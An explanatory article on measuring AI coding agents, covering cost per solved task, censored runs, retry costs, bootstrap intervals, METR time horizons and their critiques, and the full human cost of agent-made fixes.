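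Agent time per solved task still favors an agent that quits early. If the second agent gives up on each hard task after one minute, it spends 9 minutes in total, or 4.5 per solved task, compared with 12.2 for the first agent. This measure counts a 5-minute task and a 40-hour task as one success each. Dividing the expert time for the solved tasks by the agent's total time accounts for the difference in task length. The first agent completed 2,510 minutes of expert work in 61 minutes, or about 41 per minute, while the second completed 20 in 9 minutes, or about 2 per minute.

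### Runs stopped by a limit

Survival analysis can use censored runs, those cut off before the agent finished, to estimate completion times. Suppose an agent makes ten runs at one task with a 30-minute limit. Five succeed, after 4, 8, 15, 20 and 25 minutes. A server outage ends two runs at 10 minutes, and the other three reach the limit.

The Kaplan-Meier method tracks the share of runs that are still unfinished, multiplying it by (n − 1)/n whenever one of n active runs succeeds. The first two successes reduce the share to 90% and then 80%. The outage leaves six active runs, so the next success multiplies 80% by 5/6 to give 67%, and the last two successes reduce it to 53% and 40%. The estimated chance of success within 30 minutes is therefore 60%, although only five of the ten runs succeeded, because the outage is not evidence of how the two lost runs would have gone.

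This agent's median completion time is 25 minutes, but its successful runs average 14.4 minutes. Evaluators can also report the restricted mean survival time, which is the area under the curve up to the time limit. Here, runs spend an average of 21 of the first 30 minutes unfinished. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies both methods to agents that can end an episode by making a claim, and treats episodes with no claim by step 20 as censored.

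If an agent submits a wrong answer after 10 minutes, evaluators should keep the run in the count as unfinished until the limit. Treating it like the outage would assume that it had the same chance of later success as the runs still going, even though the agent had stopped working.

Generous time limits avoid much of the problem. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the leading models now rarely or never run out of time. But generous limits also let an inefficient agent use many more tokens. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit the time limit, so its total understates what it would have used without one.

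### When to divide the cost of a run by the pass rate

The $2 per fix for the refund bug is the cost of a run divided by the pass rate ($1.50 ÷ 0.75). Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define this measure for a single problem as

cost of a correct solution = expected cost of one attempt ÷ chance of success

The formula works because an agent with success chance p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed. It assumes that attempts are independent and that p stays the same. If the agent can never solve the task, the expected effort is infinite.

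Dividing the average cost of a run by the pass rate for a whole benchmark gives what the evaluators spent per success. It doesn't predict the cost of retrying the failed tasks until they are solved, because those tasks are harder than average. *The Retry Tax* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a 90% chance of solving each task in one half of a benchmark and a 10% chance for each task in the other half. Its pass rate is 50%, so at $1.50 a run, each success costs $3. After one attempt at every task, 90% of the unsolved tasks are hard ones. Retrying until every task is solved would cost an average of $1.67 for each easy task and $15 for each hard one, or $8.33 overall.

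Huang proves that when attempts are independent, cost the same and have a fixed chance of success on each task, retries never lower the cost per solved task. The cost stays the same only if every task has the same chance of success.

Huang also measured the effect with the records that Bai and colleagues released for the harness OpenHands and GPT-5. Huang averaged over the possible orders of the four runs on each SWE-bench Verified task and stopped each sequence at the first success:

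| Attempts allowed | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task | Cost per additional solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.7% | $0.70 | |
| 2 | 66.1% | $0.92 | $3.02 |
| 3 | 68.5% | $1.13 | $6.96 |
| 4 | 70.0% | $1.32 | $10.14 |

If every task had a 59.7% chance of success, four attempts would have solved 97% of them. The agent actually solved 70%, and the tasks first solved on the fourth attempt cost more than 14 times as much as those solved on the first. The average cost was still only $1.32 because most of the solved tasks were cheap. Across 12 other combinations of model, harness and settings on the same tasks, four attempts typically raised the cost per solved task by 77%, but on τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, the increase was 24%.

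More retries give ever smaller gains. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions about how difficulty varies, the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts eventually shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). Between one and four attempts, the OpenHands figures correspond to an α of about 0.2. If that continued, halving the unsolved share from 30% to 15% would take roughly 100 attempts per task. Four attempts are too few for a firm extrapolation, but they show clearly that a few more retries wouldn't halve the unsolved share.

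These results apply to retries that start from scratch. An agent can do much better if it gets feedback on why its last attempt failed. Feng and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 25% of their tasks in at least one of three independent attempts, but 55% in three successive attempts with test results in between. Time per solved task fell from 105 minutes for single attempts to 80 minutes with feedback. Users can expect a similar benefit only if their tests are as good as the benchmark's.

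### Repeated runs, several people and similar tasks

An evaluator with several runs per task should average them within each task before combining the tasks. Otherwise, a task with ten runs would count ten times as much as a task with one. The arithmetic mean is the natural choice within a task for predicting a bill. If runs typically differ by a factor of 1.34, as in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, the arithmetic mean is only about 4% higher than the geometric mean, so the choice between them hardly matters.

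The choice between the geometric and arithmetic mean matters more for human times than for agent runs, because people differ more than runs do. METR's geometric mean works well for rating difficulty. If people's times are log-normal and typically differ by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler's analysis implies, the arithmetic mean is about 41% higher than the geometric mean. An employer who gave the tasks to such people at random should then expect to pay for about 41% more hours than the sum of METR's task times.

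*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of computer use, similarly combines two annotators' time ranges by taking the geometric mean of their midpoints. If one annotator chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other 2 to 5 hours, the midpoints would be 20 and 210 minutes, and the combined time would be 65 minutes. That is a reasonable compromise, but readers can't tell from it that the midpoints differed tenfold, so the original ranges are worth publishing as well.

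Some benchmarks also contain families of near-identical tasks. Suppose task 1 in the five-task example came in nine versions with the same times. If all 13 tasks counted equally, the geometric mean speed-up would fall from 7.3 to 3.8, although the new tasks add almost no information. Kwa and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. The nine versions then count as much as three separate tasks, and the speed-up is 5.4. Giving each family the weight of a single task would restore 7.3. The square root is a compromise between these two weightings, since tasks in a family are rarely exact copies.

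### Intervals from a small number of tasks

The bootstrap is a common way to estimate how much a result depends on the choice of tasks. A program draws as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the five-task example, these ranges are:

| Method | Speed-up | 95% bootstrap interval |
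|---|---|---|
| Ratio of totals | 41 | 4.1 to 56 |
| Mean of ratios | 16 | 3.5 to 38 |
| Geometric mean of ratios | 7.3 | 3.5 to 22 |
| Median ratio | 6 | 2.5 to 60 |

No average can make up for having only five tasks. The ratio of totals is at most 6 in the third of draws that leave out task 5, and at least 33 in the rest. Its interval runs from 4.1 to 56, but no draw gives a ratio between 6 and 33. The median seemed stable, yet it has the widest interval because a draw can easily contain three copies of the easiest or hardest task, which then sets the median.

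Adding tasks where they are scarce makes estimates much more precise. When METR (2026) more than doubled its number of long tasks in January, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

The program should draw whole tasks instead of single runs, because eight runs at one task reveal little about other tasks. Kwa and colleagues draw task families first, then tasks within them, then runs, and repeat this 10,000 times. To compare two agents, the program should use the same tasks for both in each draw. *Accelerate Bench* does this with its 32 tasks and finds Claude Opus 5.5 between 0.1 and 18.2 points ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol. Its intervals leave out variation between runs. Over repeated runs of the whole benchmark, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Hy4-Preview had standard deviations of 2.5 and 4.4 points.

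Bootstrap intervals can also be too narrow. Huang tested them on simulated data with known answers, using 13 combinations of design, method and target. In two of the 13, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so in only 54 of 64 datasets (84%). Those simulations had 164 and 500 tasks, so there is little reason to trust the exact ends of an interval based on 20 tasks.

Cost per solved task is also a difficult measure to use when successes are rare. If an agent solves two of 20 tasks, about 12% of bootstrap draws contain neither of them, which makes the cost per solved task infinite in those draws. Reporting tasks solved per $100 avoids this, because a draw without successes gives zero.

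### Which summaries to publish together

A benchmark should publish both the ratio of totals and the geometric mean of the ratios. If they are close, readers can use either. If they are as far apart as 41 and 7.3, a few long tasks dominate the ratio of totals, and readers should look at those tasks before relying on it. Both figures should cover only solved tasks, and comparisons between agents should use only the tasks that both solved.

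The other figures that belong with them are:

- the total, median and geometric mean of expert time and of agent time
- the numbers of tasks, runs per task, solved tasks and runs that hit a limit
- the total expert time of the solved tasks
- spending on all runs divided by the number of solved tasks, with the rule for retries
- an interval from resampling whole tasks, or task families where there are any.

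Reports should accompany their summaries with a table of every run's task, result, time, tokens and cost, so that readers whose work has a different mix of short and long tasks can recalculate the averages.

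## How are expert time and agent success combined into a time horizon?

An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure partly because agents reach top scores on individual benchmarks too quickly for those scores to show long-term progress. By this measure, GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019 and o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025.

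### Fitting the curve

The calculation needs two facts about each task: the expert time and the share of the agent's runs that passed. Suppose an agent makes eight runs at each of six tasks, one of which is the refund bug:

| Expert time | Successful runs | Success rate | Fitted chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 of 8 | 100% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 7 of 8 | 88% | 93% |
| 45 minutes (refund bug) | 6 of 8 | 75% | 79% |
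| 2 hours 15 minutes | 5 of 8 | 63% | 51% |
| 6 hours 45 minutes | 2 of 8 | 25% | 22% |
| 20 hours 15 minutes | 0 of 8 | 0% | 7% |

The last column comes from a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's expert time, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the agent's chance of success is 1/2 for any β. A program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. For these 48 runs, h is 138 minutes and β is 1.19.

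A research note on modelling choices by METR (2026) gives the horizon for any other success level p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% chance of success, the term in brackets is 1/4 and the horizon is 43 minutes. The refund bug takes slightly longer than that, so the agent's fitted chance of fixing it is slightly below 80%.

Two agents with the same 50% horizon can differ a lot in reliability. If β were 0.6, the example agent's 80% horizon would be less than 14 minutes. In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 data, the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. For Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, the gap was about tenfold, with an 80% horizon of roughly 70 minutes and a 50% horizon of roughly 12 hours. Part of that gap comes from the fitting method, as explained below.

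### A horizon is measured in human time

The formula doesn't include the agent's running time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may never have worked for two hours. If the model's servers became twice as fast, the runs would get shorter but the horizon would stay the same, unless a time limit had been cutting runs off. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things.

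The 50% in a time horizon is an average across tasks, so a model can pass some tasks of that length every time and fail others every time. METR looked at how GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome, compared with the roughly 60% expected if expert time alone determined the chance of success.

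The task also has to be one connected piece of work. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could do them in parallel. An agent that fixes a hundred unrelated bugs overnight hasn't thereby shown a long time horizon.

### How new tasks changed old results

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15, revised 53 and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. These are some of the changes:

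| Model | Old tasks | New tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The models had not changed. METR had also switched to different software for running the tests, but it attributes most of the differences to the tasks and to random variation between runs. Most new estimates were within the old 95% intervals. The new estimate for the November version of GPT-4 was just below its old interval, which started at 4.0 minutes.

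The six-task example shows that the fit can be sensitive to a single task. If the evaluator replaces the task of 2 hours 15 minutes with another of the same length, which the agent passes once instead of five times, the 50% horizon drops from 138 minutes to 78. METR has far more tasks, but few at the lengths where the best agents start to fail.

METR recalculated its time horizons without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of its suite. For most models the 50% horizon moved by 5% to 10%, but for Claude Opus 4.6 it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from removing four machine-learning research problems, on which Opus 4.6 had done far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply very good at optimization problems. If so, the higher figure is legitimate, but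 it depends heavily on how many such problems the suite includes.

The January revision also shortened the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, because the old models' horizons went down and the recent ones' went up. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. Kwa and colleagues had expected the trend to be more reliable than any single horizon, because an unusually easy set of tasks would raise all the estimates together. That is reasonable for a random draw of tasks, but the January changes didn't move all the estimates in the same direction.

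### Current values

The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra. The upper end is so high because no task in the suite takes longer than 30 hours. When an agent passes many of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate would fall. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also added its warning about measurements above 16 hours.

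The November 2026 update from Kinniment and colleagues has the longer tasks needed to measure stronger agents. Newsroom America reports that the update found continued exponential improvement on some abilities. It also gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart, close to the 131 days METR calculated in January. At that pace, an agent released in December 2026, ten months after Opus 4.6, would have a horizon of roughly 60 to 70 hours. This is an extrapolation from a very uncertain starting point.

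The update also includes work that software can't grade. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, though Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Evaluators have to decide what counts as a pass before they can include such work in the logistic curve. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

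### Does difficulty rise in a straight line?

METR's formula makes the strong assumption that an agent's log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fall linearly as the logarithm of expert time rises. Increasing expert time from 3 minutes to 30 should then lower the agent's odds of success by the same factor as increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's public data. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve:

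log-odds = α − β × f(log of expert time)

Each model has its own ability α, while f converts expert time into difficulty and is the same for all models. f can curve, but difficulty can never fall as expert time rises. If METR's assumption were correct, f would be a straight line, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Knowing whether a task takes an expert 3 minutes or 25 therefore barely helps predict whether an agent will solve it. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

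The flat stretch does not seem to be an accident of fitting. Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families, fitted their models to the rest and predicted the missing results. Their curves predicted these results better than the straight line on all 12 measures. The flat stretch may be due to the time people spend on instructions, which can make expert times for two short tasks quite different even when the actual problems differ little.

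The correction hardly matters for current agents. It mostly improved predictions for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era, and the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. The more worrying possibility is another flat stretch beyond 30 hours, which we couldn't detect because there are no tasks that long. An agent's horizon could then grow from 30 hours to 300 with only a small improvement in ability.

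Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α directly, rescaled to match METR's chart, and the points were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability at software tasks than of the literal length of task an agent can do.

### Why failing easy tasks can lengthen a horizon

The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents sometimes fail them. These failures strongly affect the fit because the penalty for each outcome is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. An outcome with a predicted probability of 0.1% has a penalty of 6.9, ten times the 0.69 for an outcome predicted at 50%. Reducing these large penalties makes the fitted curve flatter. For a strong agent, that moves the 50% point towards longer tasks and the 80% point towards shorter ones.

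METR tested this by recalculating Opus 4.6's horizons as if it had passed every run on tasks under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with the same steepness for every model best predicted results on held-out tasks. METR also found a mistake, a penalty term that made the curves too flat. Correcting it in March 2026 reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

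*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) describes the logistic curve as a convenient form, not an account of how a model's reasoning fails. It compares the curve with exponential decay, in which the chance of success halves with every additional h of expert time:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Exponential decay would fit an agent with a constant risk of a fatal mistake per unit of work. The logistic and exponential curves gave similar model rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude on Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming problems. They differ most for tasks much longer than the horizon. At ten times its horizon, the agent in the six-task example would succeed 6% of the time under the logistic curve and 0.1% under exponential decay. Predicting success on a 120-hour project from a 12-hour horizon therefore depends mostly on the choice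 of curve.

### Errors in the human times

The expert times used in the fit are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true time, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of 4. Many of the tasks listed as longest therefore probably have times that are too high, which inflates the horizons of the best agents.

To estimate the size of this effect, METR added noise to the task times, measured how much the horizons grew and extrapolated backwards to zero noise. The extrapolation reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is very imprecise. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contains, the results ranged from no effect to an increase of 150%.

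ErnestScribbler's correction for people's failed attempts instead raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If both corrections applied in full to Opus 4.6, they would mostly cancel and leave a horizon of about 10 or 11 hours. The same November 2026 reanalysis also accounted for uncertainty in the human times, which widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.

Doubling times were much more stable, moving by less than 10% in every variation. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Even the largest error ErnestScribbler considered, a factor of 2.3, is only 1.2 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, agents would reach any given horizon about five months earlier or later.

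An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. If the one-hour tasks are rated correctly but the 10-hour tasks really take 20 hours, an apparent tenfold improvement would really be 20-fold, and the true doubling time would be 23% shorter than the estimate. Stronger people doing the harder tasks could cause this kind of error, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for that bias.

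### How the token budget changes the horizon

On the UK AI Security Institute's security tasks, a 20-fold larger token budget made 80% time horizons about seven times as long. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are different, but it shows that a time horizon means little without the token budget used to measure it. METR also limits tokens and time, and before publishing a result it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

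More tokens can lengthen a time horizon in two ways, and Redwood Research argues for keeping them separate. Extra tokens let an agent finish longer tasks, and they also improve its chances on the same task, for example by letting it check its work or try another approach. The second effect is usually called inference scaling.

Capability curves, which plot success against spending, help tell them apart. The table gives points on such curves for an invented agent. The last column gives the 50% horizon, estimated by interpolating between the task lengths on a logarithmic scale.

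| Tokens allowed per run | 1-hour task | 4-hour task | 16-hour task | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 70% | 0% | 0% | 1.5 hours |
| 8 million | 80% | 60% | 0% | 5 hours |
| 32 million | 82% | 70% | 20% | 7 hours |
| 128 million | 83% | 72% | 35% | 9 hours |

With a budget of 2 million tokens, the agent never finishes the four-hour task because it runs out partway through. With 8 million, it succeeds 60% of the time. It now uses up to four times as many tokens to do four times as much work, so the number of tokens per expert hour hasn't risen. Raising the budget from 8 million to 32 million adds only 10 percentage points to the success rate on the same task. The extra tokens make the agent more reliable, but they also raise the number of tokens used per expert hour.

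The horizon combines both effects. The first fourfold increase in budget more than triples the horizon, while the last lengthens it by about 30%. An evaluator could separate the two effects by setting the budget in proportion to expert time, for example 2 million tokens per expert hour, and repeating the test at several multiples of that rate.

In the Security Institute's result, the larger token budget probably both covered the extra tokens that longer tasks need and improved reliability. The Institute's power law for minimum token use implies that a task seven times as long needs four to seven times as many tokens, but the budget rose 20-fold.

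The institute also found that time horizons grew faster across successive models with the larger budget. A low token limit caps the horizon, because even a much better model can't finish a task that needs more tokens than the limit allows. Testing each new model at the same small budget can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

### Critics of the chart and METR's own caveats

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing METR's chart as evidence that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that reading. Its tasks are mostly well-specified software work that a program can grade, and it says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate all jobs. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

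Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no interval scale. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but nobody has shown that one doubling of a time horizon is always the same increase in ability. The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes supports the objection, because several doublings there took very little improvement. The chart can therefore show that horizons grow exponentially, but not that ability does.

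Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the extrapolated trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For September 2026, Naam gives the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

Naam derived the 26.7-hour figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, not from a METR measurement. Matching the estimates to the models behind the internal data reduces the ratios to 33 and 41, which are still very large. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original suite.

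Some of the remaining gap could come from tasks that no agent could complete, an objection Naam discusses. If 10% of an employer's tasks were impossible, the agent in the six-task example would need an 89% success rate on the others to reach 80% overall, and its 80% horizon would fall from 43 minutes to 24. If 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon. Explaining part of the gap this way would not make the agent any more useful to the employer.

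Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 factors of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Performance improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, which is some evidence that the trend applies more widely than the absolute horizons. But even the messier tasks were marked automatically, and METR later found that performance drops substantially when people judge the result as a whole.

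The method also works only if expert time predicts agent success, and outside software it sometimes doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding and an April 2026 study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks, both of which found only a low correlation between the two. One can still fit a logistic curve to such data, but the resulting horizon would be of little use for predicting which tasks an agent can do.

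## When does an agent cost less than an expert?

The refund bug costs $75 if a developer fixes it and $2 in tokens if the agent does, but the $2 doesn't include the cost of the time people spend working with the agent. Someone has to describe the task, check the agent's work and fix any mistakes. On ordinary bug fixes, this time can cost far more than the tokens.

### The full cost of a finished fix

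If an agent's owner retries until an attempt is worth keeping, the expected cost of a finished piece of work is

cost = w·s + (K + C + w·r) ÷ p + w·f

Here w is the hourly wage, and s, r and f are the hours a person spends specifying the task, reviewing one attempt and repairing the attempt they keep. K is the price of one run's tokens, with each type of token charged at its own rate. C is the price of the computers that run the tests or experiments, and p is the share of attempts worth keeping. Dividing by p spreads the cost of failed attempts over the successful ones, as in cost per solved task.

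The table applies the formula to the refund bug, using a rate of $100 an hour and the Claude Opus 5.5 prices from earlier. Three in four attempts are worth keeping, so each fix takes 1.33 runs on average. The repair time is a third of the developer's 45 minutes, a ratio from a METR study described below. The other human times and the computer's price are invented.

| Part of the cost | Amount | Price per fix |
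|---|---|---|
| Specifying the task | 6 minutes | $10.00 |
| Tokens | 1.33 runs at $1.50 | $2.00 |
| Computer for the tests | 1.33 runs at $0.15 | $0.20 |
| Reviewing | 1.33 reviews of 6 minutes | $13.33 |
| Repairing | 15 minutes | $25.00 |
| Total | | $50.53 |

The agent is still cheaper than the developer, but only by a third rather than by a factor of 37.5. The 29 minutes that people spend on each fix account for 96% of the cost, so making tokens free would lower the total by only $2.

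A more expensive model can therefore lower the total cost of a fix. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, the same runs would raise that cost by $1.47, to $52, but a fix that needed one minute less repair would save $1.67, more than the increase.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, describes a fast mode that makes the model 2.5 times as fast at double the price. If the model's part of the run takes seven minutes at normal speed, the fast mode saves 4.2 minutes for $2.60, assuming that the price of cached tokens doubles too. That is a good deal if a developer would otherwise sit and wait, since 4.2 minutes of their time cost $7, but a waste of money if the run finishes overnight.

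Instead of retrying, the developer could give the agent one attempt and do the job from scratch if it fails, which has an expected cost of $59.15. The specification, run and review cost $21.65 whatever happens, and a usable attempt saves $50, so using the agent saves money only if it succeeds at least 43% of the time.

The comparison also depends on who would otherwise do the work. A developer who knows the shop's code might fix the bug in nine minutes, for $15. If that developer needs two minutes to specify the task, two to review each attempt and three for repairs, using the agent costs $14.98, or two cents less. None of these calculations includes the cost of mistakes that nobody notices in review, which could easily outweigh that saving.

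### How much work the agent leaves for people

The repair ratio comes from METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, which tested an agent on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each issue, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 38% of its runs passed the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

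METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's solutions by hand, each for a different issue. None was ready to merge into the project, including the four that passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting or similar problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of these four usable, and 42 minutes across all 15. This implies an average of about 48 minutes for the 11 that failed the tests, so starting from even a failed attempt could be better than starting from scratch.

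The 26 minutes of repair time is a rough guess that METR made by comparing each solution with the human one. Nobody timed a repair. The guess also rests on only four cases, and if those were among the easier issues, the repair would take more than a third of the original time. But these projects have unusually strict standards, and the agent got no feedback. A user could have told it to add the missing tests and documentation, which would replace some of the repair time with a few more minutes of instructions and review.

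Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now several generations old, so 26 minutes is probably too high a figure for a current agent on the same issues. But agents' work still needed repair in more recent evaluations. METR's *Notes* list a March 2026 finding that maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench Verified solutions that pass the tests. In November, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

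For the refund bug, cutting repair time from 15 minutes to five would save $16.67 per fix, eight times as much as making tokens free. Evaluators who want to know whether agents are getting cheaper should therefore time some repairs, even if they can afford only a few.

Some of the human cost of using an agent is the time of people who never used it, which a log of the agent's runs would not include. In a survey at JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues found that 55% of the 299 respondents had handled colleagues' material that they suspected was AI-generated. They spent a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it, or $160 a week at $100 an hour. Among team leads, 73% had handled such material, compared with 50% of other respondents.

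### Why savings estimated from transcripts can mislead

Estimating time savings from work people have already done with agents would cost much less than running an experiment. METR tried this in February 2026 with 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff, who had used the coding agent Claude Code in January. A language model read a summary of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful parts without AI. Dividing these estimates by the time each staff member spent gave time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

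METR regards these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff became, partly because people use agents for work they would otherwise have skipped. Suppose an agent helps someone build a dashboard in one hour that would otherwise have taken ten. The time saving is tenfold, but if the dashboard was worth only two hours of their effort, the real gain is twofold. Of eight pieces of work one staff member assessed, 3.5 would not have been done without AI, and these accounted for about 47% of the estimated time. In a May 2026 note, METR distinguishes gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in value, because they can differ greatly when people change what they work on.

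The estimated times without AI were probably too long as well. METR compared the language model's estimates with 34 human estimates, and most of the model's were higher. Typical errors were within a factor of 2 to 3. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it couldn't detect when a new session repeated a failed one. Staff members also do the work they are best at, so they would have needed less time than the generic engineer used for the model's estimates.

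The recorded time with AI can be too low, because METR counted only the 10-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Someone who types one message and then spends half an hour studying the result is recorded as working for 10 minutes, which makes the saving look larger. Several sessions in the same window count once, which is right for a person who supervises agents in parallel. The person with the largest saving ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, compared with 1.05 to 1.52 for the others. But running agents in parallel may also encourage people to start work of little value.

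Even an accurate saving on coding doesn't apply to the whole job. METR (2026), in a July note on researchers at Anthropic, uses this formula for a researcher's overall gain U:

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of time spent on coding before AI, g is the speed-up on coding, and σ measures how well additional code can replace other work. At σ = 0, the researcher needs code and everything else in fixed proportions, so faster coding soon stops helping. At higher values of σ, the researcher can get more done by shifting towards code. The table assumes β = 0.5.

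| Speed-up on coding | Overall gain, σ = 0 | Overall gain, σ = 1 | Overall gain, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 13 | 1.86 | 3.61 | 7.00 |

A 13-fold speed-up could therefore less than double output or increase it as much as sevenfold. METR doesn't know which value of σ is right for AI research, so it tests a range. In 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed the value of their work. The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, though METR warns that they may exaggerate the effect.

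### Comparing two models at equal human hours

A randomized experiment can avoid much of this guesswork, but it has become hard to find people willing to work without AI. METR's first experiment found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer with the AI tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why a second experiment, begun in August 2025, gave unreliable results. Many developers declined to take part because they might have to work without AI, so the study probably missed the people who gain most from it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably measure working time for developers who ran several agents at once. Some participants said they chose different tasks when they could use agents, as METR (2026) also reported.

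METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in November that avoided the first problem by giving everyone AI. Participants all had the same task, to make a script that fine-tunes a model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

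Because the task is fixed, easy work also can't be substituted for hard work. But the 1.8 figure compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either saves compared with working alone. It also covers only one task, which suits agents well because a program can measure every improvement.

At $150 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $540. Fable 5 was therefore the cheaper way to reach that result only if its tokens and experiments cost under $540 more than Opus 4.6's.

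### The expenditure horizon

Neither "solved" nor "expert time" has a clear meaning for research that improves a score bit by bit. In July 2026, METR proposed measuring an agent's expenditure horizon, the budget at which spending on the agent produces as much progress as spending the same amount on people. The agent achieves more than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

The definition assumes that agents make quick progress at first and then slow down more than people do. METR explains this with a model of apple-picking. An agent that can reach only the low apples may pick them cheaply, but running it again won't help it reach the higher ones. Two $1,000 runs can then achieve little more than one, even if the first achieved more than a person could for $1,000.

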